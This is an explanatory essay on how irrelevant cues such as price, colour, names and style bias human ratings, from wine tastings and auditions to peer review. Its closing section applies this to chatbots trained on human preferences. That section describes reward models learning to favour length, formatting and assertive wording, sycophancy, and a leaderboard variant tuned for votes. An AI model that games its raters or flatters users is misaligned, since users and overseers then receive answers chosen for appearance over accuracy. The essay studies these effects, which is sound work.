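Patients and students usually lack expertise in what they are judging. Experts may be harder to mislead, as the neuroscientists were when they read explanations padded with irrelevant neuroscience. Wine is a convenient test of this because some tasters train for years, and researchers can change a wine's colour or price tag without changing its flavour. But there is no independent measure of how good a wine is, so researchers check whether ratings change with the label, whether tasters agree with one another, and whether each taster rates the same wine consistently.

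### White wine dyed red

In *The Color of Odors*, Morrot, Brochet and Dubourdieu (2001) had 54 undergraduates studying wine taste a white and a red Bordeaux. Each student listed words for the smells and marked which wine had more of each smell. A week later, the students received the same white wine in two glasses, one of them dyed red with a grape pigment, and again matched each word on their list to a glass. They mostly described the dyed wine with the words they had used for the red, and the undyed wine with the words they had used for the white.

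The tasters were students, and they chose words rather than scoring quality, so the result does not show that experts can't tell red wine from white. The students also had to assign every word to one of the two glasses, a procedure that *How to transform the odor of a white wine* (2022) criticises. Both glasses held the same wine, so a student trying to place the word "blackcurrant" had little but colour to go on and could not answer that neither glass smelled of it.

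Relying on colour would normally have given the students the right answer, since a wine that looks red almost always is. Smell is less reliable. In a test by Morrot and colleagues, people who judged by smell alone whether a wine was red or white were right about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

The dye may have had a faint smell. In a check, 50 other people tried to pick the odd glass out of three without seeing the colour. They succeeded in 120 of 300 attempts, and the researchers concluded that the dye had no smell. But guessing alone would produce about 100 successes, and it would produce 120 or more less than 1% of the time. If people noticed the dye in a tenth of the attempts and guessed in the rest, they would succeed about 120 times. A difference that faint probably doesn't explain why the students described the wine as a red.

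### False prices

In *Marketing actions can modulate neural representations of experienced pleasantness*, Plassmann, O'Doherty and colleagues (2008) scanned the brains of 20 people as they tasted wine. The tasters believed they were trying five wines at different prices, but there were only three. The researchers presented one wine at both $5 and $45, and another at both $10 and $90. People rated the same wine as more pleasant at the higher price, though no more intense. Activity in the medial orbitofrontal cortex, a part of the brain associated with experienced pleasure, was also higher. When people tasted the wines without prices, their ratings were unrelated to the retail price. Schmidt, Skvortsova and colleagues (2017) found a similar effect of price on pleasantness in another brain-scanning study, *How context alters value*.

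To study people drinking wine normally rather than through a tube, Werner, Birkhaeuer and colleagues (2021), in *Price information influences the subjective experience of wine*, tested 140 visitors at a public event at the University of Basel. Each visitor tasted three Italian red wines twice, once without a price and once with one. The price shown for the mid-priced wine was always true. For the cheapest and most expensive wines, visitors were randomly assigned to see the true price or a false one. The table shows how much people liked each wine on a scale from 1 to 6.

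| Retail price in Swiss francs | No price shown | True price shown | False price shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.53 | 2.53 | 3.04 (shown as 40) |
| 32 | 2.68 | 2.66 | – |
| 65 | 2.36 | 2.60 | 2.36 (shown as 16) |

Quadrupling the stated price of the cheapest wine raised its rating by about a third of a standard deviation. Lowering the stated price of the most expensive wine had no significant effect on its rating, but only about 70 people saw each price, so the study could easily have missed an equally large drop.

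Other studies also found that price affects ratings, but they disagree about whether high or low prices matter more. Almenberg and Dreber (2011) found that revealing a high price before tasting raised ratings only among women, and that revealing a low price did not lower ratings. In a pilot experiment that avoided deception, *Half-Blind Tasting* (Goldstein, 2020) found that a $5 price tag lowered a wine's ratings more than a $50 tag raised them.

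The Basel visitors could also taste differences that did not affect how much they liked the wines. Without seeing prices, they gave the three wines average intensity ratings of 2.73, 3.22 and 3.72, in order of retail price. There was only one wine at each price, so this match could be a coincidence. False prices did not noticeably change the intensity ratings, and they seem to have affected how pleasant people found the cheap wine more than how strong it tasted.

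### Whether a label changes the taste

A taster who sees a high price may enjoy the wine more, or she may enjoy it no more but rate it higher because she assumes an expensive wine must be good. The brain scans favour the first explanation, but activity in a brain region is indirect evidence of what someone tastes.

Lee, Frederick and Ariely (2006), in *Try it, you'll like it*, tested whether information changes how a drink tastes or only how people judge it, by varying when they received the information. They offered drinkers in pubs ordinary beer and "MIT brew", the same beer with a few drops of balsamic vinegar. One group never learned about the vinegar, another learned before tasting, and a third learned after tasting but before giving an opinion. If knowing about the vinegar affects only people's judgment, it should count against the beer whether they learn before or after tasting, but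 if it changes the taste, they have to learn beforehand.

Nearly 400 people took part in three experiments in Cambridge, Massachusetts, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Strange Brew*. When the ordinary beer was Budweiser, people preferred the version with vinegar unless they had heard about the vinegar before tasting. In all three experiments, the preferences of people who heard about it after tasting did not differ significantly from those of people who never heard. In two of the experiments, people chose which beer to have a full glass of, so they had a reason to choose the one they liked.

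This is good evidence that expectations can change the experience itself. They may also have some effect on judgment, because people who were told about the vinegar after tasting liked the beer slightly less than those who were never told. People may also form an opinion at the first sip and be slow to revise it, which would weaken the effect of any later information.

If a price tag changes the taste, a drinker who says the $90 wine was nicer may be describing his experience accurately. He is wrong only if he thinks the wine itself caused the difference, much as Nisbett and Wilson's students were wrong about why they disliked the Belgian instructor's accent. Paying him to be accurate would not help, and a warning might come too late. A competition that wants to reward the wine itself must hide the label before anyone tastes. A dinner host has less reason to hide it, because the guests really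 do enjoy the wine more.

### Price and liking in blind tastings

Antonio Rangel, one of Plassmann's co-authors, defended the influence of price. According to Caltech, he argued that it makes sense to combine sensory information with other information about an experience. Price and quality are correlated, so it is reasonable for the brain to take price into account. In lens model terms, he was claiming that price has ecological validity. It has that validity for a particular drinker only if that person would like expensive wine more than cheap wine without knowing the prices.

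*Do More Expensive Wines Taste Better?* (Goldstein, Almenberg and colleagues, 2008) analysed 6,175 ratings of 523 wines from 17 tastings in the United States. Neither the 506 tasters nor the people serving them knew a wine's identity or price. The tasters rated each wine bad, okay, good or great. About 12% of them had some wine training, such as a sommelier course.

Overall, people liked more expensive wines very slightly less. Price explained about 0.1% of the variation in ratings, a correlation of roughly −0.03. By Dunlap's formula, the more expensive of two wines would get the higher rating about 49% of the time. When ratings were converted to a 100-point scale, a tenfold increase in price lowered the predicted rating by four points among untrained tasters and raised it by seven among trained ones. The difference between the two groups was statistically significant, but the positive relation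 among trained tasters was not significant at the 5% level, so it may be close to zero.

These results provide little evidence about very expensive wine. The bottles cost between $1.65 and $150, but the middle 80% cost only $6 to $15, so most of the evidence is about whether a $15 bottle tastes better than a $6 one. The contrast between trained and untrained tasters was even stronger within this narrower range, so a few famous bottles don't explain it.

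Ordinary drinkers may have trouble detecting the differences that experts value. Goldstein and colleagues describe two experiments by Roman Weil in which people tried to find the odd one out of three glasses. One experiment compared a good vintage with a bad one, and the other compared a producer's reserve and regular bottlings. The prices differed about tenfold, yet people succeeded only 41% and 40% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. Even those who could tell the wines apart were about equally likely to prefer either one.

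Trained tasters may prefer expensive wine because they recognise quality that others miss, because they have learned what expensive wine tastes like and come to like it, or because people with unusual palates are more likely to take wine courses. Price is also a questionable measure of quality, because critics help to set it. Goldstein and colleagues cite evidence that good ratings from the critic Robert Parker raised the price of Bordeaux, so trained tasters whose judgments match the price may partly be matching Parker's taste.

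### The same wine three times

Even without an objective standard of quality, an expert should give the same wine roughly the same score twice. *An Examination of Judge Reliability at a major U.S. Wine Competition* (Hodgson, 2008) tested this with 65 to 70 judges a year from 2005 to 2008. Each panel of four tasted 30 wines, including some that organisers had poured three times from the same bottle. Only about 10% of judges kept their scores for the same wine within a single medal group. Another 10% sometimes gave the same wine a bronze for one glass and a gold for another.

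The first figure sounds worse than it is. A judge who gave a wine its usual medal 80% of the time would give all three glasses that medal only about 51% of the time (0.8³), and would do this for every wine even less often if the test included several such wines. The swings from bronze to gold are harder to excuse. Judges also tasted many wines in a row, so tired palates may explain some of the inconsistency.

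A study summarized by UC Davis counted judges as reliable if they ranked the same wines best and worst both times, even if their scores changed. A judge who became harsher through the day could pass that test and still give the same wine different medals. Hodgson found that judges were more consistent about wines they disliked than about wines they liked, so they may be better at rejecting poor wines than at choosing between good ones.

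In a later study, Hodgson (2009) compared the results of 13 American wine competitions. Of the 2,440 wines entered in more than three of them, 47% won at least one gold medal, but 84% of those gold medal winners also received no award in another competition. Winning gold at one competition did not make a wine more likely to win gold at another, and Hodgson concluded that chance greatly influenced which wines won gold.

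Chance alone can easily produce that many winners. If every competition gave gold to a random 12% of its entries, a wine entered in five would have a

1 − 0.88⁵ ≈ 47%

chance of winning at least one. A producer who keeps entering competitions will therefore often get a medal to print on the label, and shoppers won't know how many competitions the wine lost.

The 84% figure is less damning because a gold-medal wine with a 37% chance of winning nothing in each of four other competitions would win nothing in at least one of them 84% of the time. It would still receive an award in most of them. Wineries also probably avoid entering their worst wines, and this restricted range of quality may make judges seem to agree less than they would about wine in general. Competitions may also differ consistently in taste. The independence of the gold medals is strong evidence that they are a poor way to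 identify the best wines, but judges could still agree about bad ones.

### Old and new violins

Violins by Antonio Stradivari have an even stronger reputation than famous wines. In *Preferences among old and new violins*, Claudia Fritz, Joseph Curtin and their colleagues tested whether that reputation holds up in a blind comparison. In a hotel room, 21 experienced violinists tried three new violins, two Stradivaris and one violin by Guarneri del Gesù. The players wore darkened goggles, and a dab of scent on each violin hid any distinctive smell. The old violins were worth about $10 million together, roughly a hundred times as much as the new ones. Thirteen players chose a new violin as the one they would most like to take home. Among the players asked about the origin of their chosen violin, three guessed correctly, seven guessed wrongly and seven had no idea.

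Ten soloists later compared six old and six new violins, with similar results. According to The Strad, they guessed whether a violin was old or new correctly 31 times and incorrectly 33 times. In *Listener evaluations of new and Old Italian violins* (2017), Fritz, Curtin and colleagues moved the test to concert halls, where soloists played behind a screen to 55 listeners near Paris and 82 in New York. In both halls, listeners thought the new violins carried better than the Stradivaris, and the New York audience also preferred them. The Paris listeners correctly guessed whether a violin was old or new 122 times out of 273, or 45%.

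In New York, the soloists and the audience agreed almost 90% of the time about which of two violins they preferred, so they could hear differences between the instruments. But those differences didn't match the violins' age or price.

The tests included few violins, and the selection may have favoured the new ones. For New York, the researchers picked three of the 15 new violins that makers had submitted, but had to take whichever Stradivaris they could borrow. Curtin makes violins, and blinding protected the players' judgments from his interest but not the choice of instruments. *Materials Engineering of Violin Soundboards by Stradivari and Guarneri* also points out that blind tests with recordings, where listeners could switch freely between violins, have favoured Stradivaris. It objects that live tests depend on memory and don't match the violins for loudness. Matching loudness would make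 tone easier to compare, but it would also remove differences that matter to a soloist, who has to be heard over an orchestra.

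## Reforms that make ratings follow substance

The most direct way to stop raters responding to a cue is to hide it, as in a blind wine tasting. Many orchestras use screens so that audition juries can't see who is playing, and the researchers who compared old and new violins also used screens. Other reforms change the question raters are asked, the scores, or who combines the evidence.

### Auditions behind a screen

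American orchestras mostly adopted screens to hide auditioning musicians from evaluators between the early 1970s and the late 1980s. In *Orchestrating Impartiality*, Goldin and Rouse (2000) tested whether this helped women, using records of 7,065 musicians in 588 audition rounds at eight orchestras. In the raw data, women did slightly worse relative to men when there was a screen. Goldin and Rouse suspected that screens had drawn in weaker female applicants, so they compared the results of musicians who had auditioned both ways. In preliminary rounds with no semifinal to follow, 28.6% of these women advanced with a screen and 19.3% without one. For men, the figures were 20.2% and 22.5%.

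Goldin and Rouse (1997) reported in an earlier draft that a screen raised a woman's chance of advancing from certain preliminary rounds by 50%, and her chance of winning the final severalfold. These claims became famous. According to The Jakarta Post's *Can blind auditions help women succeed* (2019), the statistician Andrew Gelman could not work out where the numbers came from, and Goldin replied that they came from people who had auditioned both with and without a screen. The published figures fit her answer, since women in this group advanced 28.6% of the time with a screen and 19.3% without, a 48% increase. The claim about finals rests on only 40 attempts by women, who won 4 of 17 with a screen and 2 of 23 without.

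The result for preliminary rounds is also imprecise. Women gained 11.6 percentage points relative to men, but the published standard errors imply a 95% interval from about −2.5 to 26. In semifinals, women did worse with a screen. Jonatan Pallesen notes in *Orchestrating false beliefs about gender discrimination* that the main regressions contain one p-value below 0.05, and correcting for eight tests raises it from 0.042 to about 0.33. De Sousa (2024), in *The Nobel Journey of an Economics Detective*, adds that only three orchestras changed their policy during the period studied, and that the screen's effect on women was not significant in that smaller sample. Goldin and Rouse acknowledged that some of their key estimates were not significant. Their data are consistent with either a large benefit for women or no benefit.

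*Orchestrating Equality of Opportunities* (Parodi, Périvier and colleagues, 2024) found clearer evidence that seeing the player affects juries, though not always to women's disadvantage. The study analysed 1,339 performances from the later rounds of auditions at 13 French orchestras. Its model implies that for an instrument with 10% female players, a woman's odds of advancing were about 1.5 times a man's behind a screen, but only about half a man's without one. For an instrument with 75% female players, the pattern reversed. Juries that could see the players seem to have favoured whichever sex usually plays the instrument. If American juries did the same, screens would have helped women on some instruments and men on others, making an average effect on women hard to detect.

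The French orchestras did not choose at random which rounds to hold behind a screen. Parodi and colleagues also assume that the jury's blind decisions were right, and nobody checked how well the musicians later played in the orchestra.

### Papers without names

Peer review allows a cleaner experiment, because a journal can send the same paper to many reviewers. *Nobel and novice* (Huber, Inoua and colleagues, 2022) used a finance paper by Vernon Smith, a Nobel laureate, and Sabiou Inoua, a little-known researcher at the same institute. The main comparison covers 313 reviewers who agreed to review the paper before seeing any author's name. Each reviewer's copy named only Inoua, only Smith or neither.

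| Name on the paper | Recommended rejection | Recommended acceptance or minor revision |
|---|---|---|
| Inoua | 65% | 10% |
| None | 48% | 24% |
| Smith | 23% | 59% |

The experiment can't show which group judged the paper correctly, because there is no independent measure of its quality. A laureate's name is also some evidence that a paper is good. But reviewers could read the whole paper, and there seems to have been a halo effect, because those who saw Smith's name gave higher marks even to the figures and tables, which were identical in every copy.

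Hiding names may help unknown authors less than these figures suggest. Reviewers who agreed to review after seeing Inoua's name in the invitation were milder than those who accepted an anonymous invitation. Naming the author in the invitation is the more usual procedure, and complete anonymity gave Inoua no statistically significant advantage over it.

The journal *Functional Ecology* ran a larger test by randomly hiding or showing authors' names on real submissions. *Double-blind peer review affects reviewer ratings and editor decisions* (2023) reports that reviewers gave lower ratings on average when they didn't know who had written a paper. Authors from richer and more English-speaking countries did much better than others when reviewers saw their names, but about as well as others when the names were hidden. Hiding names did not change the gap between men and women.

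Blinding fails when reviewers can guess the author. Functional Ecology's *Single vs double-blind peer review* (2019) warns that ecologists may recognise colleagues by the species, place or question they study. Optional anonymity is also unlikely to help much, because authors who benefit most from being recognised are the least likely to choose it.

### Narrower questions

Hiding a cue will not help if evaluators are answering the wrong question. The University of Toronto partly addressed this problem by changing how it describes its student questionnaire. Its validation report (University of Toronto, 2025) treats the answers as students' accounts of their learning experiences, not as a measure of teaching quality or effectiveness.

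The report draws on 967,817 completed surveys. Students in the same course agreed fairly well, and 14 to 18 responses were enough for a reliability of 0.80. But students would also agree if they were all responding to the teacher's charm, and the university had little data linking the answers to any outside measure. Course averages on the main questions correlated with one another at 0.78 to 0.92, so each question added little information beyond the others. The report advises against using the survey as the only basis for important decisions about staff. The new description changes nothing if a promotion committee still ranks teachers by the average, so this advice matters more.

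Washington and Lee University, a small college in Virginia, changed the questions on its student evaluation form. *One piece of the puzzle* (Woodzicka, Greer and colleagues, 2025) describes a form with questions about seven things students can observe, such as whether expectations were clear and whether they could act on the feedback they received. The form has no questions about how much students learned, how well the teacher knows the subject or how good the course design was. The Harvard physics experiment supports leaving out the question about learning, since students there felt they had learned less in the classes where they learned more.

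The form collects only written answers, partly because staff tend to read too much into small differences between scores. This makes it harder to rank teachers on such differences, but whoever summarises the comments may also be biased. Woodzicka and colleagues cite evidence that requests for general comments are especially likely to produce biased remarks about gender and race, so the wording of each question matters. They tested the form on 99 students but did not run a controlled study, so nobody yet knows whether it leads to better decisions.

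### Correcting the scores

Some raters are harsher than others, and a teacher who gets several harsh ones will look worse than she is. If each rater judges many people, and some of those people are also judged by other raters, a statistical model can estimate each rater's severity and remove its effect from the scores.

Dexter, Vasilopoulos and Fahy (2025), in *Adjusting for Resident Rater Leniency or Severity Improves the Reliability*, corrected for leniency and severity in 3,302 ratings that 85 trainee doctors gave to 108 anaesthetists. Differences between raters accounted for 40% of the variation in scores, and differences between anaesthetists for 22%. Before the adjustment, no anaesthetist differed significantly from the average, but afterwards 7 were significantly below it and 17 significantly above.

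The new analysis also changed how the ratings were scored. The original averaged 11 questions, while the new one recorded only whether a trainee had given the top mark on all of them. It's unclear how much this change and the adjustment each contributed to the larger number of significant differences. The researchers also didn't compare the new scores with an independent record of how well the 24 supervised, so the increase does not by itself show that the new scores were more accurate.

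Students also choose their courses, so some teachers face harsher or more prejudiced raters than others. Ayllón, Lefgren and colleagues (2025), in *‘Sorting’ Out Gender Discrimination and Disadvantage*, estimated each student's generosity and gender bias by comparing that student's ratings of male and female teachers. The mix of students put women at a disadvantage in some courses and men in others. Raising every woman's ratings by the same amount would therefore make some ratings less fair, and the researchers propose a correction based on which students are in the class.

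School teachers' ratings also depend partly on which pupils they are assigned. Researchers who followed the same teachers from year to year found that when a class was one standard deviation better in earlier achievement and behaviour, observers rated the teacher 0.07 standard deviations higher and pupils rated the teacher 0.13 standard deviations higher. The teachers' measured effect on pupils' progress did not rise correspondingly. In a simulation, correcting observers' ratings for the make-up of the class moved Black teachers up by about eight percentile points.

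As with adjusting student ratings for grades, any such correction can also remove real differences, for example if good teaching attracts generous students.

### Comparing essays in pairs

Severity stops mattering if raters don't give scores. In *comparative judgement*, a judge reads two essays and says which is better. A harsh judge who thinks both essays are poor and a lenient one who thinks both are good can still choose the same essay.

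The method goes back to the psychologist Louis Thurstone, who in 1927 showed how to turn choices between pairs into a scale. In a common version, every essay has a quality value, v, and the chance that judges prefer essay A to essay B is

e^v(A) / (e^v(A) + e^v(B)).

Suppose judges prefer A to B three times out of four (odds of 3 to 1) and B to C two times out of three (2 to 1). The model multiplies the odds and predicts that judges will prefer A to C by 6 to 1, or about 86% of the time. On the scale, A is ln 3 ≈ 1.1 above B, and B is ln 2 ≈ 0.7 above C. With hundreds of essays, a computer finds the values that make the judges' actual choices most likely, so no judge needs to see every pair.

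In 2019 San Verhavert and colleagues combined data from 49 such assessments and found that each piece of work needed 10 to 14 comparisons for a reliability of 0.70, and 26 to 37 for 0.90. At 12 comparisons each, 100 essays would require 600 judgments, since every judgment covers two essays. Double marking would require only 200 readings, though comparing two essays can be quicker than marking one carefully.

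The reliability figures can also mislead. Some systems save time by pairing essays that seem close in quality. An essay that wins early by luck then faces other early winners, and its later results do little to correct its position. Tom Bramley showed by simulation in 2015 that this pairing can make even random choices look reliable.

Comparative judgement is a good remedy for differences in how harshly markers grade, but like averaging, it does not reduce a preference that markers share, such as one for longer essays. Seeing two versions side by side may even make style more influential, as it did when people judged explanations that contained irrelevant neuroscience.

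### Decisions by formula

An employer who has a test score, an interview score and a reference usually weighs them in his head. He could instead put each on a common scale, multiply it by a fixed weight and add the results. In 2013 Nathan Kuncel and colleagues combined studies that compared people's judgments with formulas for the same candidates. The formulas predicted job performance with an average validity of 0.44, compared with 0.28 for the people, even though the people often had more information about the candidates. By Dunlap's formula, these validities mean that the better-rated of two candidates would be the better worker about 65% of the time when a formula rates them and 59% when a person does.

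One reason is that a formula always gives the same answer to the same evidence, so its R(s) in the lens model equation is 1. In the earlier example, R(e) and R(s) were both 0.8 and the judge already had ideal weights. Replacing that judge with a formula that used the same weights would raise validity from 0.64 to 0.80. A charming conversation also has no effect on a formula's result unless someone gives the conversation a score.

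The main weakness of combining scores by formula is that an interview score inflated by charm still counts in full. The method therefore works best when each score is already a decent measure, which is an argument for structured interviews. The formula's advantage disappears if managers overrule it whenever they have a strong feeling about someone.

Employers need a record of how earlier candidates performed to weight predictors properly. Those without one can still benefit from giving every useful predictor the same weight, which Robyn Dawes showed in 1979 often beats expert judgment.

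### Keeping score of forecasts

When the truth later becomes known, raters and advisers can be scored against it. In 1950 the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed a way to score weather forecasts. In its simplest form, the *Brier score* is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

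Price and Stone's two financial advisers each judged 18 of 24 stocks correctly. To keep the arithmetic simple, we can assume the confident one is 90% sure every time and the cautious one 75% sure.

1. When both are right, the confident adviser scores (1 − 0.90)² = 0.01 and the cautious one (1 − 0.75)² = 0.0625.
2. When both are wrong, the confident adviser scores 0.90² = 0.81 and the cautious one 0.75² = 0.5625.
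3. Over all 24 stocks, the confident adviser averages (18 × 0.01 + 6 × 0.81)/24 = 0.21, and the cautious one (18 × 0.0625 + 6 × 0.5625)/24 ≈ 0.19.

The cautious adviser wins despite being further from the truth on 18 of the 24 stocks. In general, someone who says q about events that happen with probability p will score on average

p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

The second term is a penalty for misstating the odds, and it is zero only when q equals p. A forecaster who wants a good score should therefore say what she believes. Justified confidence still earns a good score, since an adviser who was 90% sure and right 90% of the time would score 0.09.

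Such advisers would need to make about 130 independent predictions before a gap this small became statistically significant. They must also answer the same questions, because anyone can score well by forecasting only near-certainties.

From 2011 to 2015, IARPA, a research agency for the American intelligence services, ran a forecasting tournament on questions about world events. Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers led the winning team, the Good Judgment Project, which recruited thousands of volunteers. The team randomly assigned some volunteers to a short course in probability and some to work in groups, and both improved accuracy. Each year it also moved the top 2% of forecasters into elite teams. According to Tetlock, about 70% of these "superforecasters" were still in the top 2% a year later, far more than luck would produce. Working in elite teams may explain some of that consistency.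 Still, track records identified people who went on to forecast well, whereas a confident manner had not predicted accuracy among the pundits Tetlock studied earlier.

### When outcomes mislead

Outcomes can arrive too late to judge people fairly. Suppose a financial crisis has a 5% chance of starting in any year. One analyst says 5% every year and another says 1%. In each year without a crisis, the second gets the better Brier score. The chance that no crisis will start for ten years is 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 60%, and in that case the less accurate analyst will have the better record the whole time. A final exam can also come too early, as the Air Force Academy's later-course results showed.

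People can also improve an outcome measure without improving what it is supposed to measure. In 1996 Chicago's public schools began to impose serious consequences on pupils and schools based on a particular test. Brian Jacob reported in 2005 that scores on that test rose sharply, but that younger pupils did no better on a low-stakes state exam. People can also improve their record by choosing easier cases. In 2003 David Dranove and colleagues concluded that when New York and Pennsylvania published death rates after heart surgery, doctors and hospitals responded partly by avoiding sicker patients.

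A second measure that nobody gains from improving, such as the state exam in Chicago, can reveal the problem. It has to stay free of consequences, or people will start working towards it too.

### Which reforms have the best evidence

The table ranks the reforms by how strong the evidence is that they make judgments more accurate, a stricter test than whether they change the ratings.

| Reform | Evidence of greater accuracy | Does it need a criterion? |
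|---|---|---|
| Combine evidence by formula | Strong, from many comparisons with later performance | Yes for the best weights, no for equal weights |
| Score people against outcomes | Strong for short-term forecasts | Yes |
| Hide the cue | Strong that ratings change, weaker that they improve | No |
| Compare in pairs | Good for agreement between judges, weak for resistance to style | No |
| Adjust the scores | Good that raters differ, weak that corrected scores are more accurate | No for severity, but yes to check that the correction removes only error |
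| Ask narrower questions | Weak, mostly pilots and reliability figures | No |

Paying raters for accuracy also requires someone to know the right answer. A reward made Dr. Fox's later audiences listen for content, but the researchers could offer it only because they had written a test.

Wine competitions, essay exams and journals have no agreed criterion, and most universities rarely or never measure later learning. The top two reforms rank highest partly because they are used where researchers can check the results, whereas a screen might greatly improve auditions without anyone being able to prove it. An institution without a criterion can still hide cues that everyone agrees are irrelevant, such as the author's name on a paper. It has much less basis for deciding whether to hide a cue that might be part of the substance, such as a lecturer's delivery.

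## Which findings carry over to AI models trained on human ratings

Orchestras and journals use ratings to choose between existing players or papers, but AI developers also use ratings to change the systems being rated. A chatbot answers a question, people or programs rate the answer, and training makes similar answers more or less likely. If raters overvalue style, the chatbot may start to produce more of it.

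### From choices to training

In a common method, raters see two answers to the same question and pick the better one. Developers use these choices to train a *reward model*, which scores answers. They adjust the model until its scores predict the raters' choices as well as possible, using the same formula that comparative judgement uses to turn choices between essays into a scale. Unlike comparative judgement, a reward model must also score answers that no rater has seen, using only their text. If raters usually picked the longer answer, the model will tend to give long answers high scores.

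The chatbot then writes new answers, and the reward model scores them. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that training makes higher-rated answers more likely and lower-rated ones less likely. OpenAI combines several reward signals, including whether answers are correct, so raters' taste is only one influence on the result.

### What selection does to a biased rating

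Suppose a chatbot writes 16 answers to a question and the one with the highest rating wins. Each answer has substance q and style s, both measured in standard deviations from the average answer. Its rating is

R = q + b·s,

where b is the weight raters give to style relative to substance. If style and substance have a correlation of ρ, the winner's expected substance is

1.77 × (1 + bρ) / √(1 + b² + 2bρ).

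The best of 16 random draws from a bell curve is, on average, 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. The rest of the expression is the validity of the ratings, which is their correlation with substance.

| Weight on style (b) | Correlation of style and substance (ρ) | Validity | Winner's substance | Winner's style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.00 | +1.77 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.71 | +1.25 | +1.25 |
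| 2 | 0 | 0.45 | +0.79 | +1.58 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.81 | +1.43 | +1.69 |
| 2 | −0.6 | −0.12 | −0.22 | +1.53 |

When style and substance are unrelated, selecting answers by biased ratings still improves substance, but by less. Selection makes substance worse than average only if bρ is below −1. This requires raters to care more about style than substance, and style to come at the expense of substance, as when an answer praises the user's plan instead of warning about it. If answers with better style usually have better substance too, even a strong bias does little harm.

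The formula assumes that substance and style follow bell curves, that the 16 answers are independent, and that ratings contain no random noise. It also describes a single choice, whereas training repeats the process and shifts the whole range of answers. The correlation may change during training. At first, longer answers may be better because they cover more of the subject. Once most answers cover it, extra length is more likely to be padding, but a reward model trained on the earlier answers will still give longer answers higher scores, which makes the formula too optimistic.

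### Length and formatting

Most of the evidence on length and formatting comes from chatbot leaderboards. On sites such as Chatbot Arena (now Arena), visitors ask a question, read answers from two anonymous chatbots and vote for one. *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena* (Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, August 2024) added differences in length and formatting to the model that turns votes into a ranking, to estimate how each chatbot would do against rivals with a similar style. The ranking changed noticeably, and length had the largest effect.

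Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a similar leaderboard. Answers 2,000 tokens (very roughly 1,500 words) longer than the competing answer won 67% of the time, and those 2,000 tokens shorter won 20%. Users also tended to prefer answers that took longer to load. Scale AI suggests that users associated the wait with more thorough work, but acknowledges that an unmeasured factor could explain the link.

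In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) analysed 137,293 votes from Compar:IA, a leaderboard run by the French government. Bold text and varied vocabulary were most consistently linked to winning. After adjustment for other features, an answer with one standard deviation more bold text than its rival had 11% higher odds of winning, equivalent to winning about 53% of votes instead of 50%. The advantage is small in any one vote, but if raters share the preference, pooling thousands of votes to train a reward model will not remove it.

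Bold text mattered less in longer conversations. It improved an answer's odds by 15.8% when users voted after one question, but by only 3.1% when they voted after several. The figures for varied vocabulary were 16.2% and 13.7%. Users who keep talking may judge more by what they read than by how the page looks. But users choose whether to continue, so those who do may already differ from those who don't. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes the data, warns that some users may not read both answers carefully.

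Adjusting for all the measured features moved 36 of the 116 chatbots by at least ten places. On the site's public leaderboard in July 2026, adjusting for length and formatting moved GPT-5.3 from 47th to first and Mistral Medium from second to 28th. But the adjusted rankings were not clearly more accurate. The correlation with the broadest independent measure of capability was 0.72 for the raw ranking, 0.70 after adjusting for formatting and 0.64 after adjusting for all the measured features. The difference between the first two could easily be chance.

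In the selection model, adjusting for style can lower validity, because removing everything that correlates with style also removes part of substance. The adjusted ratings have a validity of √(1 − ρ²). When b is 1, the adjustment lowers validity from 0.89 to 0.80 if ρ is 0.6, but raises it from 0.71 to 1 if ρ is 0. A leaderboard's operators therefore cannot tell from votes alone whether an adjustment has improved the ranking. As with essay length, they would need an experiment that changes the presentation and keeps the content the same.

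Leaderboard votes also don't show what happens in training, but *From Lists to Emojis* provides more direct evidence. It reports that reward models, like people, favour lists, bold text, links and emojis, and that biased examples making up less than 1% of the data were enough to introduce a significant bias.

### Clinicians as raters

In *Preferred, Not Safer*, Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026) tested whether experts look past presentation. More than 736 clinicians chose between anonymous answers to medical questions and scored the answers for accuracy, harmlessness and other qualities. In 5,168 comparisons with complete data, length, clarity and completeness predicted the clinicians' choices slightly better than accuracy and harmlessness did.

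Clinicians preferred an answer they had scored as no more accurate than the other in 39% of comparisons, and one they had scored as no safer in 46%. In most of these cases, the two answers had tied scores. Clinicians chose the answer they had scored as less accurate only 2.1% of the time, and the less safe one 4.0% of the time. Completeness also probably doesn't count as style in medicine, since an incomplete answer may omit a warning.

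But the true error rate could be higher than these figures. The same clinician chose between the answers and scored them, so a halo effect could have raised the accuracy score of whichever answer the clinician liked. A fairer test would have one group choose and another check the answers against medical guidelines.

### The Llama 4 episode

In its April 2025 announcement of Llama 4 Maverick, quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, Meta advertised the leaderboard score of an "experimental chat version". According to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025), that version ranked second, or fifth after adjustment for style. The standard version later ranked 32nd.

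The leaderboard's operators said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the experimental version "to optimize for human preference". They published more than 2,000 comparisons involving that version, whose answers were long and heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons.

Adjusting for style lowered the experimental version by only three places, far less than the gap between it and the standard version. Its answers may also have been better in substance, or voters may have liked something the adjustment did not cover, such as a warm tone. In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, Chen, Chiang and colleagues have since extended the method to emojis and sentiment. The difference in rank may also exaggerate the difference in quality, because many chatbots had nearly the same score.

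*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) lists well over a dozen of Meta's private variants on the site. A company that tests many variants and promotes the one with the most votes is doing what the selection formula describes, but with whole models instead of single answers. The list does not show how Meta chose among them.

### Confident wording and long explanations

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo told chatbots to answer either assertively or cautiously in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023). Paid raters found fewer factual errors than the researchers did, and they missed more errors in assertive answers. Assertiveness correlated with ratings of overall quality (0.68). Llama 2, which Meta had trained on many human preferences, was more assertive than other models whose answers got similar ratings. This is only weak evidence about the effect of that training, because the models differed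 in many other ways.

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024; journal version 2025) measured readers' trust more directly. The 301 participants read questions with a chatbot's answer and explanation, then estimated the chance that each answer was right. They overestimated accuracy when given the chatbots' usual explanations. Longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate.

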